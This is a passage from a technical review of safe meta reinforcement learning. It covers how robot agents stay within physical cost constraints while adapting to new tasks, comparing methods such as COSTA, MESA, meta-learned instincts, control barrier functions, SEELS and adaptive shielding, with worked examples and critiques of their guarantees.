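*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that have the same dynamics and rewards but different cost functions, so they differ only in what is forbidden. Its method, COSTA, learns from stored data and interacts with the environment only at meta-test.

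An encoder trained on stored data can learn to identify tasks from the wrong signal. If the robots in the data kept to the left in task 1 and to the right in task 2, the encoder can distinguish the tasks by where the robot went and ignore the costs. If a robot then happens to go left at meta-test, the encoder will identify its task as task 1.

COSTA breaks this link by relabelling the data so that the encoder has to tell tasks apart by their costs. For each training task, it learns a model that predicts whether a transition incurs a cost. It then takes a trajectory from task 1, replaces its costs with those predicted for task 2, and trains the encoder to place the relabelled version far from the original. It also relabels a trajectory from another task with the costs predicted for task 1, and trains the encoder to place it near other data from task 1.

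To identify a new task, COSTA stores up to ten task representations for each training task and tries them out in the new environment. It stops a trial once the total cost exceeds the limit by a set tolerance. It then ranks the trials, putting safe trials with high reward first, and infers the task from the best. If a trial succeeds, the policy was probably in a situation like those in its training data, where the encoder is most reliable.

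Guan and colleagues compared COSTA with other ways of inferring the task in six environments with simulated ant and cheetah robots. All used the same underlying algorithm for learning safely from stored data. The table shows averages over the six environments, with costs scaled so the limit is 1.

| Method | Reward, stored context | Cost, stored context | Reward, after adapting online | Cost, after adapting online |
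|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSTA | 697 | 0.43 | 689 | 0.45 |
| FOCAL | 656 | 0.65 | 593 | 3.86 |
| CORRO | 701 | 1.80 | 599 | 5.42 |
| PEARL | 626 | 1.85 | 611 | 4.66 |
| IDAQ | – | – | 583 | 2.58 |
| FOCAL, given the task's identity | – | – | 637 | 0.53 |

FOCAL's average cost was well within the limit when it inferred the task from stored data, but nearly four times the limit when it had to collect its own data. Telling it which task it faced brought the cost back down to 0.53. Its policy could therefore act safely, and the violations came from misidentifying the task.

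When Guan and colleagues removed the ranking step and averaged over all the trials instead of selecting the best, the cost rose from 0.40 to 4.50 in one environment and from 0 to 2.52 in another.

COSTA's low costs are for the policy it settles on and don't include the trials before it. Each trial can slightly exceed the cost limit before it stops, and with three training tasks and ten representations of each, there could be 30 trials. Like MASE's emergency stop, COSTA assumes that the robot can stop safely. Guan and colleagues say they have tested the method only with small numbers of tasks.

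The type of cost signal limits how safe the trials can be. COSTA's costs are either 0 or 1, so the robot gets no warning before it crosses a boundary. It can learn about its task by entering a place that another task would forbid and incurring no cost, but it risks a violation if that other task could be the real one. Li and colleagues' agent observes a graded reading, such as the gap between its speed and the limit. If the limit differed between tasks, one reading at low speed could reveal the limit before any violation.

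## Can safety be learned separately from the policy that adapts?

ISDAC's filter keeps the same weights on every new task, so the agent cannot unlearn it. In gradient-based adaptation, each update changes the weights that make the policy cautious along with those that make it skilful, so an update that helps on the new task may undo what the policy learned earlier about hazards.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured this loss on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained a policy that was safe on one layout, retrained it on a layout with different holes, then tested it on the first layout again. In squares where some move leads into a hole, the retrained policy still chose a safe move 88 per cent of the time. But the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 10 per cent, because a single wrong move on the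 usual route can make the whole episode unsafe.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, found something similar with a simulated robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug while it works through a series of tasks. Although the rule about the mug never changed, violations under CPO jumped when the arm switched from a tap task to a button task, and jumped again when the button task was repeated later.

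Coursey and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered on earlier tasks. On its own, it preserved skill about as well as ordinary training but did not improve safety. Combining it with a cost penalty in the reward eliminated the jumps, but the arm's success rate was 14 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. The alternative is to handle safety in a separate part of the agent, which either stays fixed or changes under its own rules.

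### Meta-learned instincts

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, split the agent into two networks. The policy network learns each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The instinct network sees the same observations, and its weights never change during a task. For each direction of movement, it outputs an action a_I of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then executes

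a = m·a_P + (1 − m)·a_I,

where a_P is the policy's action, including its exploratory noise. Suppose the policy proposes a step of 0.1 towards a hazard, and the instinct network outputs m = 0.2 and a step of 0.05 away from it. The agent moves 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02, a small step back.

A genetic algorithm trains both networks. Each of the 480 candidates in a generation has its own starting weights for the policy, learning rate, noise level and instinct weights. To score a candidate, the algorithm lets it explore each task for 2,000 steps, updates the policy from that experience, and runs the updated policy once without noise. The score combines the reward on this run with a penalty of 10 for every exploratory step inside a hazard. The algorithm then copies the best tenth of the candidates, with small random changes, to produce the next generation. The genetic algorithm penalises violations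 during exploration, which MAML's outer loop does not.

The test environment is a flat square with four hazard zones. The agent starts in the centre and must find one of four goals. It senses its own position and the distance to nearby hazards but not the goal, so it has to learn the goal's location from the reward. Grbic and Risi compared the full system with versions that lacked some part of it. In the table, goal scores closer to zero are better.

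| Agent | Average violations | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Meta-learned policy, trained without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Untrained policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| First agent with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| First agent's instinct with an untrained policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

An agent meta-trained without the instinct avoided hazards just as well but often failed to reach the goals. The instinct let the agent explore close to the hazards without entering them.

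The last row gives less support for a separate safety module, because the instinct kept violations near zero with the policy it had evolved alongside but only halved them with an untrained policy. The evidence on adaptation is also thin, because the four hazard zones never moved and the test goals were the four used in training. A network that receives the agent's position as input could memorise which areas to avoid.

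Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, dealt with part of this. They gave the instinct network the policy's proposed action as an extra input, so that it could respond to a policy it had never met. They also dropped the expensive outer loop. First they trained a policy to reach goals in an environment without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 hazards, and trained the instinct on the reward

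(1 − 100h)·m·r·15,

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress towards the goal. The factor m makes the instinct's reward shrink whenever it takes control, which discourages needless intervention. The formula has a flaw, since moving away from the goal inside a hazard multiplies two negative numbers and earns a large positive reward. The frozen policy heads for the goal, so this may have happened rarely.

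The researchers then paired the instinct with an untrained policy on two new Safety Gym tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box. In the button task, the median run had 608 collisions over about 64,500 training episodes, about one per hundred episodes. A policy pretrained on the original task but without an instinct collided far more often. The agent with the instinct moved more slowly and earned slightly less reward on the button task, where it sometimes got stuck because hazards blocked its path. The method assumes that hazards look the same to the sensors as they did in training, which was true in these tasks even though the hazards were in new places.

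### MESA: a safety critic that adapts

An instinct that never changes is of little use if the robot's body changes. A leg with a dead motor can turn a safe stride into a fall. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, consider tasks in which the same states are always unsafe but the actions that lead to them differ. They meta-learn a safety critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. During training, the target for Q(s, a) is

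c + γ_risk·(1 − c)·Q(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 0.9, a certain crash three steps ahead gives a risk of 0.73.

The method has three phases:

1. **Meta-training.** The algorithm applies MAML to the critic, using stored data from several environments. It looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps produce an accurate critic for any one of them.
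2. **Adaptation.** The critic takes gradient steps on a small dataset from the new environment. A recovery policy learns from the same data to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk.
3. **Use.** A task policy starts to learn in the new environment. If the critic's estimate for its proposed action is at most ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from the new experience.

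C-MAML also shares a safety critic between tasks, but uses it only to shape the policy's updates, so the critic cannot stop a dangerous action. Applying MAML to a critic instead of a policy also avoids the need for fresh episodes from a half-trained policy, because the inner gradient steps use stored data.

Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be pessimistic at first and less so as the task policy learns. They attribute this to datasets that "largely consist of constraint violations", but violations make up only 3.5 to 28 per cent of the training data. A better explanation may be that the critic estimates risk under the policies that collected the data. Many of those policies acted at random, and an action that is harmless for a competent robot is risky if random actions follow it.

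MESA was tested in five simulated environments. In the two navigation tasks, the agent has to avoid walls, and its response to commands varies. In the cart-pole tasks, the pole's length ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 in training and is 1 in testing. In the last two environments, a running cheetah or ant has lost power in one joint and must keep its head or torso off the ground.

| Environment | Training datasets | Steps in each (violations) | Steps from the new environment (violations) |
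|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
| Cart-pole | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The most informative comparison was with a critic trained on all the data pooled and then adapted on the same small dataset. The two performed similarly in the navigation tasks, where Luo and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour hardly depends on the dynamics. MESA's advantage was largest with the cheetah and the ant, where losing a different joint changes what is safe. This is good evidence that meta-learning the critic helps when the tasks really differ.

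The reported violations, however, cover only the third phase. A random policy collected the small dataset from the new environment, and the ant's torso was on the ground for 11,200 of the 40,000 steps. Episodes continued after a violation, so one fall can account for many of these steps, but the robot still had to fall in the new environment before MESA could protect it there. The method therefore doesn't provide anytime safety, because violations occur before the task policy takes its first action.

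A smaller dataset reduces this harm. With the cheetah, Luo and colleagues found little loss of performance when they used a quarter of the original data, about ten episodes, though at the original rate these would still include 600 violations. With an eighth of the data, the critic became noticeably worse. The researchers suggest that accident logs from earlier robots could replace the training data, but a truly new environment would have no such logs.

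After training only on complete failures, MESA also handled partial power loss, in which the affected joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their strength. It again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. Partial failures were new to the critic but milder than those in training, so this is weaker evidence about how it would handle worse hazards.

### Can the recovery policy recover?

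Detecting danger is useful only if the recovery policy can get the robot out of it. MESA's recovery policy minimises the critic's risk estimates, so it tends to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates. An error in the critic can therefore affect both the decision to intervene and the choice of recovery action.

Recent work often trains the recovery policy separately. *SEVI* (2026), a method for learning on real robots, trains it on recordings of a human operator steering the robot away from failure, with 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot inserting a USB plug. This provides experience near the danger without requiring the robot to fail at random, but a person has to make new recordings for each task. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) changes the trigger, so that the recovery policy takes over when a learned world model predicts that the cost of the next few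 steps will exceed a threshold. Both methods address one task at a time, so they improve a component of MESA without showing that it adapts to new tasks.

A robot can also practise recovery in a simulator. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies from randomly disturbed starting states, rewarding the robot for staying upright near a normal pose. The policies for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Go1 stabilised the robot with high probability. The policy for the ant, which had two million steps of training, did not. Even this test may have been too easy, because the researchers started the ant face up every time, and a task policy that is still learning can flip it onto its back.

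### Masking actions as tasks arrive

MESA needs data from the new environment before the agent starts work there. In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan, Xu and Zhu propose policy masking, which is meant to keep a robot safe throughout a series of tasks by making unsafe actions very unlikely.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts masking, which changes the options before the agent chooses, with methods that change an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Suppose the policy on Frozen Lake gives four moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first leads into a hole. Multiplying that move's probability by 0.001 and rescaling leaves the agent with a 0.07 per cent chance of making it. The policy's relative preference among the three safe moves does not change.

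The remaining probability of a fall has to be tiny if the robot makes many decisions. At 0.07 per cent per decision, the chance of at least one fall in 1,000 such decisions is about 50 per cent. A mask also has to identify unsafe actions before the agent tries them. A map of the holes would be enough on Frozen Lake, but a robot on an unfamiliar floor doesn't have a map of where it is slippery.

Yuan, Xu and Zhu use a second level of reinforcement learning to update the meta-parameters, which determine where adaptation starts. They assume that each task depends on the one before it. In the upper-level problem, the state is the current task and the action is the choice of meta-parameters for the next task. Suppose a delivery robot usually works on dry floors, but wet days tend to follow one another. A single starting point fitted to all past tasks would suit dry floors. The upper-level policy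 can learn to choose a wet-floor start after a wet day and a dry-floor start otherwise.

Each upper-level decision takes a whole task to evaluate, so data are scarce. The method therefore uses an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse stored records of earlier choices. It will still make some poor choices as it learns. Because the mask applies to whatever policy results, a poor starting point should reduce the robot's reward without making it less safe, provided that the mask is correct.

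The tests on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half Cheetah and Hopper cover masking for both discrete and continuous actions. Frozen Lake has four possible moves and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, has three, so a mask can check every action. Half Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper use continuous joint torques, which cannot all be listed. The 2022 survey found no existing method for continuous masking and proposed one that maps every action the agent might choose into the verified safe set. Yuan, Xu and Zhu compared their method with Meta SRL and with variants of FTML, which fits the starting point to past tasks, and SAILR, which intervenes when an action looks unsafe.

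### Hazards the module has not met

A fixed module can miss a hazard that differs only slightly from the ones it was trained on. *AnySafe* (2025) trained three safety filters for a robot that moves objects, each for a different forbidden region, then moved the forbidden region to a place between two of the old ones. None of the three filters detected the violation. AnySafe's own filter detected it, using an image of the forbidden situation as an extra input. But somebody has to supply that image, so this kind of filter can adapt only to hazards that people already know about.

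A safety critic can also misjudge familiar hazards if its training data lacks the actions the task policy takes. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that critics often learn mainly from the actions of a safety policy, which is trained only to avoid failure. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic gets almost no data on dragging one across a table, which the task policy is likely to do. MESA reduces this problem by updating its critic as the task policy learns. *FAITH* (2026) keeps unsafe and nearly unsafe transitions in a large store of past experience, so the critic still trains on them after the task policy has changed.

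Some modules can adapt without gradient steps. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions and uses the estimate to screen actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives shields from mathematical proofs that leave some physical quantities unknown. These shields can protect any agent, including one that is meta-learning across environments. Their guarantee allows a small probability of failure in each episode, and these probabilities add up over a training run.

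*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether a safety module should stay fixed. It transferred learned safety features from a button-pressing task to a goal-reaching task in Safety Gym, using CPO to train the agent. The agent met its constraint sooner with the transferred features than without them, even when they were frozen. When the policy was transferred too, the agent satisfied the constraint better if the features kept learning than if they were frozen. The two tasks involve similar hazards, which makes this a favourable test for frozen features.

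### What the agent cannot learn behind a filter

If a safety critic rates a dangerous action as safe, the agent may try it, and the resulting violation corrects the estimate. But if the critic rates a safe action as dangerous, the recovery policy takes over and the agent never finds out that the action was safe. Suppose the only way to a goal is a narrow bridge that is safe to cross, but the critic estimates the risk at 0.3 and the threshold ε is 0.2. The agent never crosses the bridge, so the estimate can fall only if the critic generalises from other places. MESA's initial pessimism prevents early violations, but it also makes the critic more likely to overestimate risk.

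*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a safety filter need not stop the agent from finding the best safe policy if the filter is valid, meaning that it reliably keeps the agent safe. In its experiments with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, one filter is provably valid because the car can always stop, and a stopped car is safe. Another filter relies on a learned value function and has no such proof, but it reduced violations considerably. A walking robot cannot always stop safely, so it may have to depend on a learned filter.

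An agent that learns behind a filter may also come to depend on it. FAITH's task policy trains only on reward, using experience collected with the filter on, and the robot needs both the policy and the filter when deployed. Training only on reward avoids the conflict between reward and cost, but it gives the policy no direct reason to become cautious. Anisimov and colleagues object that such filters may hide the loss of safe behaviour without preventing it. The instinct experiment illustrates the dependence, since violations rose from 0.05 to 8.6 when Grbic and Risi switched the instinct off.

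Anisimov and colleagues instead restrict how far the policy's weights can move. Starting from a safe policy, their algorithm computes a range for each weight so that any combination of weights within these ranges is provably safe. After each gradient step, it resets any weight that has left its range to the nearest permitted value. On the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, this method kept every episode on the first layout safe, and the policy still learned the second layout perfectly. On an 8 × 8 grid, performance on the new layout dropped slightly.

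The method requires a finite set of states and a complete list of the unsafe actions in each, which rules out most robots for now. Its certificate also covers only the original task. If a new task has a hole where the original had solid ice, every policy within the permitted ranges may lead the agent into it.

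## Can a learned dynamics model keep adaptation safe?

A safety critic such as MESA's learns from examples which actions tend to lead to a violation. Control theorists usually start from a model of how the system moves and calculate which actions are safe. The calculation can be wrong if the model is inaccurate, and nobody knows the right model for a new task in advance. Meta-learning can supply a good initial model, trained on data from many related systems, along with a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. On the new system, the controller updates the model as data arrive and allows only actions that are safe under every version of the model that is still plausible.

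### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is at least 0 if the state is safe. For a robot near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall in metres, minus a small clearance. The controller must choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the robot may approach the wall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks with it, and at h = 0 the robot may not get any closer. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

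The condition works well as a safety filter. At each control step, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. For many robots the condition is linear in the action, so this is an optimisation problem small enough to solve in real time.

Suppose dh/dt = u + d, where u is the robot's commanded speed away from the wall and d is an unknown drift caused by wind or a slope. With h = 1 and α = 1, the condition is u + d ≥ −1. If the controller knows only that d lies between −0.8 and 0.8, u must be at least −0.2 to allow for the worst drift. If adaptation then narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1, u may fall to −0.9, and the robot can approach the wall much faster. But if the true d is −0.5, setting u to −0.9 gives dh/dt = −1.4, which breaks the condition.

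The robot doesn't hit anything at that moment, because h is still 1. But if it keeps choosing the lowest u that the filter permits, h reaches 0 after about 1.25 seconds. Under the original bound of 0.8, the same robot with the same drift would have slowed down and settled at h = 0.3. Safety therefore depends on the bound being correct, and updating it confidently but wrongly is less safe than leaving it unchanged.

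The condition can also fail for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Non-greedy Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which studies spacecraft manoeuvring close to each other, describes two. First, if h depends only on position and the action is a thrust, the action does not appear in dh/dt, because thrust affects position only through velocity. High-order barrier functions handle this by placing similar conditions on higher derivatives of h. Second, thrust is limited, so the action needed to satisfy the condition may be unavailable. A speed limit has the same effect in the wall example, where a bound of 0.8 requires u to be at least 0.8 when h = 0. If the robot's top speed is 0.5, the filter has no permitted action once h falls below 0.3.

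### Exploring before attempting the task

In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied robots that must reach a goal while their dynamics are uncertain, for instance because they carry an unfamiliar payload. Their planner checks whole trajectories against every plausible model instead of using a barrier function, and it may classify the task as still too dangerous to attempt.

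The model predicts the next state as a known part plus a learned correction. For each coordinate of the state, the correction is θᵀφ(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action, φ is a neural network that outputs a list of features, and θ is a list of weights, the network's last layer. Offline, Lew and colleagues train φ on trajectories from many systems, together with a normal distribution over θ that describes how the systems differ. Online, φ stays fixed and only θ adapts, by Bayesian linear regression:

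Λₜ = ΦᵀΦ + Λ₀ and θ̄ₜ = Λₜ⁻¹(ΦᵀG + Λ₀θ̄₀).

Here θ̄ₜ is the current best estimate of the weights and Λₜ is its precision, which is large when the uncertainty is small. Φ contains the features of the transitions so far, and G contains the corrections the robot observed. Adapting only the last layer makes a proof possible. Lew and colleagues point out that adapting the whole network by gradient descent, as MAML does, is a non-convex problem, which makes guarantees hard to obtain.

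The plausible models are those whose weights satisfy (θ − θ̄ₜ)ᵀΛₜ(θ − θ̄ₜ) ≤ βₜ², with

βₜ = σ[ √(2 ln( √(det Λₜ / det Λ₀) / δ′ )) + √(χ²·λ_max(Λ₀)/λ_min(Λₜ)) ].

Here σ is the noise level, δ′ is a small share of the total failure probability δ, χ² is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The first term grows slowly as data accumulate, but Λₜ grows faster, so the set shrinks in the directions the robot has explored. For a single unknown such as the drift d, with σ = 0.18, a prior precision of 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an initial bound of about 0.8. Roughly 40 observations reduce it to 0.1.

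Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in these sets at every time step. The proof needs two main assumptions about the meta-trained model:

- For every system in the family, some choice of θ reproduces the true dynamics exactly.
- The prior is wide enough. With the stated probability, the true θ lies within the region that the prior marks as plausible.

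Engineers can test both on held-out data before deployment, although such tests provide little evidence about systems unlike any in the data. To show that the robot also stays safe, Lew and colleagues further assume that a known controller can keep it inside a safe starting region, whatever its true dynamics. Like the simultaneous Slater condition, this assumption gives the robot something safe to do before it has any data. Throughout, they assume that disturbances are bounded and that the dynamics do not change during the episode.

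The algorithm, SEELS, alternates between two planning problems. It first looks for a trajectory that reaches the goal and stays clear of obstacles under every plausible model and every allowed disturbance. If it finds one, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the robot explores along a trajectory that is safe under every plausible model and ends back in the starting region. SEELS chooses this trajectory to favour states and actions with a high value of ½ Σ ln(1 + φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ). This sum, taken over the coordinates of the state, measures how much the robot is expected to learn. After exploring, the robot updates θ and tries again to plan a route to the goal.

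Under all these assumptions, Lew and colleagues prove that the robot meets all constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the task takes. This guarantee is stronger than the check in Li and colleagues' filter, where small risks accepted at successive steps can add up. It still holds if no safe route to the goal exists, in which case the robot keeps exploring near its starting region.

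Lew and colleagues tested SEELS on 250 simulated problems in which a free-floating spacecraft carries cargo past obstacles. The total mass ranged from 25 to 60 kilograms, and the centre of mass could be up to 7.5 centimetres off along each axis. They compared SEELS with a planner that uses only the average model and with a version of SEELS that uses random features instead of meta-learned ones. A run succeeds if the spacecraft reaches the goal without breaking any constraint, and with δ = 0.1 at least 90 per cent of runs should succeed.

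| Planner | Success, low noise | Success, high noise | No collision, low noise | No collision, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS | 93.2% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| SEELS with random features | 59.6% | 54.4% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Average model only | 19.6% | 37.2% | 39.6% | 58.8% |

The version with random features follows the same procedure with the same δ but falls far short of 90 per cent. Lew and colleagues attribute this to the random features, which cannot represent the true dynamics as accurately as the proof assumes. The algorithm could not detect that its guarantee no longer applied. This version also explored only once per problem, compared with more than twice for SEELS, so its estimated uncertainty may have fallen too soon.

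SEELS does not quite match the theory either, because the theorem requires the exact set of states the robot could reach, and SEELS approximates this set from 1,000 or 2,500 sampled models. With low noise, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 left the success rate at 93.2 per cent. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining failures come from this approximation, which can make the set too small.

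They also ran SEELS on a real robot of about 16 kilograms that floats on air bearings over a granite table. In one run, it first applied almost no force, which was enough to reveal the table's tilt. It then made two more aggressive manoeuvres to learn the robot's mass and inertia before heading for the goal. It broke no constraints, while the planner that relied on the average model hit obstacles. SEELS sometimes failed to reach the goal, for instance when noisy measurements led to a bad update or the gas tanks ran low. In these cases it found no feasible route, and the robot stayed near its starting region.

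SEELS has no rule for how much exploration is enough, other than finding a safe route. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds a rule that ends exploration once the uncertainty is within a chosen tolerance at every state and action the agent can safely reach. As in SEELS, the agent explores only with policies that are safe under all plausible dynamics and end in a safe set.

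### Meta-learned models inside the barrier condition

Planning whole trajectories is slow. In the hardware tests, SEELS took about five seconds to compute an exploration plan. A barrier function is evaluated only at the current moment, so it suits fast robots.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, put a meta-learned model directly into the barrier condition. They do not learn how every coordinate of the state moves. They learn one number, the total effect of the unknown forces on dh/dt, which corresponds to d in the wall example. The model has the same structure as Lew and colleagues' model, with features trained offline and a Bayesian last layer that adapts online. If it predicts d with mean μ and standard deviation s, the condition in the wall example becomes

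u + μ − βs ≥ −αh.

The mean corrects for the expected drift, and βs allows for error. With more data s falls, and the filter permits bolder actions.

Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with a chosen probability if β is large enough. They write that the required value is too conservative in practice and use 1.96, the usual figure for a 95 per cent confidence interval. With the ten features in their first experiment, the theorem requires a β of about 6.7 before any data arrive, assuming a 5 per cent failure probability and a prior that is equally uncertain in every direction. A value of 1.96 covers one prediction at one moment, provided the model is right, but the proof of safety over the whole run no longer applies. Lew and colleagues, by contrast, used their theoretical bounds in the experiments.

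In the tests, a simulated point moved towards a target past round obstacles while an unknown force pushed it off course. The model was trained on 20 or 50 earlier tasks, with 30 samples from each, and began the new task with 20 samples from a trajectory already known to be safe. When the model received more samples during the run, the point passed the obstacle almost as closely as it did under a controller given the exact force. In a test with three obstacles and no further samples, a worst-case filter and a filter using an ordinary Gaussian process were both too conservative to let the point through, while the meta-learned filter did much better.

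This is good evidence that meta-learning reduces needless caution. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the strength of the unknown force was exactly in the middle of its training range, though one obstacle had a radius of 1.2, above the training maximum of 1.0. The results are also individual trajectories, so they give no violation rate to compare with the 95 per cent.

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to a real remote-controlled car. Its method, SafeDPA, trains a dynamics model in simulation, where friction, payload and disturbances are known. The car cannot measure these conditions directly, so a second network infers a compact code for them from recent states and actions. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tune both networks on a small amount of real data, which can come from a human driver. On the car, a barrier filter corrects the policy's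 actions and adds a fixed margin ε to the barrier condition.

The theorem requires the margin ε to exceed the combined effect of errors in the predicted motion without any action, the predicted effect of the action, and the inferred code. It assumes these errors have known upper limits in every state and condition. As printed, the theorem subtracts ε from the requirement, which would loosen it, but the filter correctly adds ε. The margin does not grow when the car encounters unfamiliar conditions, so fine-tuning has to make the errors small enough beforehand.

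Xiao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SafeDPA, in which a car had to avoid collisions while dragging a box or chairs that had appeared in neither the simulation nor the fine-tuning data. They report a safety rate 300 per cent higher than the baselines' under unseen disturbances. Without fine-tuning, the car sometimes collided, which suggests that simulator errors alone could exceed the margin.

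*Bayesian Meta-Learning on Control Barrier Functions with Data from On-Board Sensors* (2023) meta-learns the barrier function instead of the dynamics. This helps when the robot's dynamics are known but the locations of hazards are not.

### Recent filters that adapt online

Several recent barrier methods drop meta-training and learn during the run. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) corrects its dynamics model online with a neural network, and its tests included a 38-gram quadrotor in wind of 18 kilometres per hour. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines an online correction with a margin based on recent prediction errors. In its 150-second physical experiments, the predicted correction took about 35 seconds to get close to the measured one. A warm start made the controller steadier at the beginning, but small violations remained. A meta-learned prior should help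 most in this early period.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large bank of candidate models, for example with different winds and payloads, instead of learning one. Its filter ranks the models by how well each predicted the last few moments, then enforces the high-order barrier condition for every model whose error is within a tolerance of the best model's. The tolerance sets how many models are included, from only the best one at zero to the whole bank when the tolerance is very large.

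In the wall example, suppose the bank contains drifts of −0.8, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and only −0.5 and 0 fit the recent data. The filter then requires u ≥ −0.5, which is safe if the true drift is −0.5. If noise leads the filter to discard −0.5 as well, it permits u = −1, and the robot approaches the wall too fast. AL-Sunni and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, since it guarantees that an action passing the filter meets the true condition only if the filter retains a candidate that adequately represents the danger.

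LBA-CBF's short memory is useful when conditions change suddenly. Lew and colleagues' confidence sets assume fixed dynamics, so old data would keep them narrow even after the wind changed direction. In simulations with abrupt wind reversals and an unknown payload, LBA-CBF flew a quadrotor safely to its goal from every random starting point, as did a filter that knew the true conditions. Other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in 0 to 88 per cent of cases. AL-Sunni and colleagues ran banks of up to 250,000 models inside the control loop, and on real hardware their method adapted to wind, the release of a payload and changing tyre friction. However, someone has to build the bank, and it must include a model close to the real conditions. A prior meta-learned from data could be used to choose the candidate models, but AL-Sunni and colleagues did not test this.

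### Adaptive shielding

Kwon and colleagues base their shield's estimate of the current dynamics on a function encoder. Hidden parameters such as mass or friction vary between episodes, and the agent never observes them. The encoder predicts the next state as

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where each gᵢ is a neural network trained beforehand and the coefficients bᵢ describe the current episode. Finding the coefficients is an ordinary least-squares problem, so no network weights change. The policy also receives the coefficients as input and can adjust its behaviour to them.

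Kwon and colleagues use a model close to Lew and colleagues', but they measure uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets a margin based on the model's past errors. In the basic version, the agent sorts its t past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. With δ = 0.02 and 99 past errors, this is the 98th. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it stays within this margin with probability at least 98 per cent, whatever the shape of the error distribution. At this δ, the formula gives no finite margin with fewer than 49 past errors. It is doubtful that errors keep coming from the same source when a robot moves into new situations, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin over time.

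The shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent is so far from danger that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It scores each action by the predicted safety distance minus 2LΓ, where Γ is the conformal margin and L limits how fast the safety distance can change with the state.
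4. It picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

For example, if an action would leave a car 0.30 metres from an obstacle and L = 1, a margin of 0.05 gives a score of 0.20 and the action passes, but a margin of 0.20 gives −0.10 and it fails. The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors compound. A fast car may therefore pass every check until it is too close to brake in time. A barrier function that takes speed into account would slow it down earlier.

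Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of time steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for moments when the shield has no safe action to choose. If a safe action always exists and the shield finds it, ε̄ is 0 and the bound is δ. For δ = 0.02 this still allows 20 violating steps in every 1,000. If ε̄ is 0.1, the bound is already about 0.12. The theorem itself says only that a suitable ε̄ exists, and with ε̄ = 1 the bound is 1, which is true of any policy. It also assumes that the prediction errors stay within the margin as often as promised. And because it concerns a long-run average, it does not cover the first steps on a new task.

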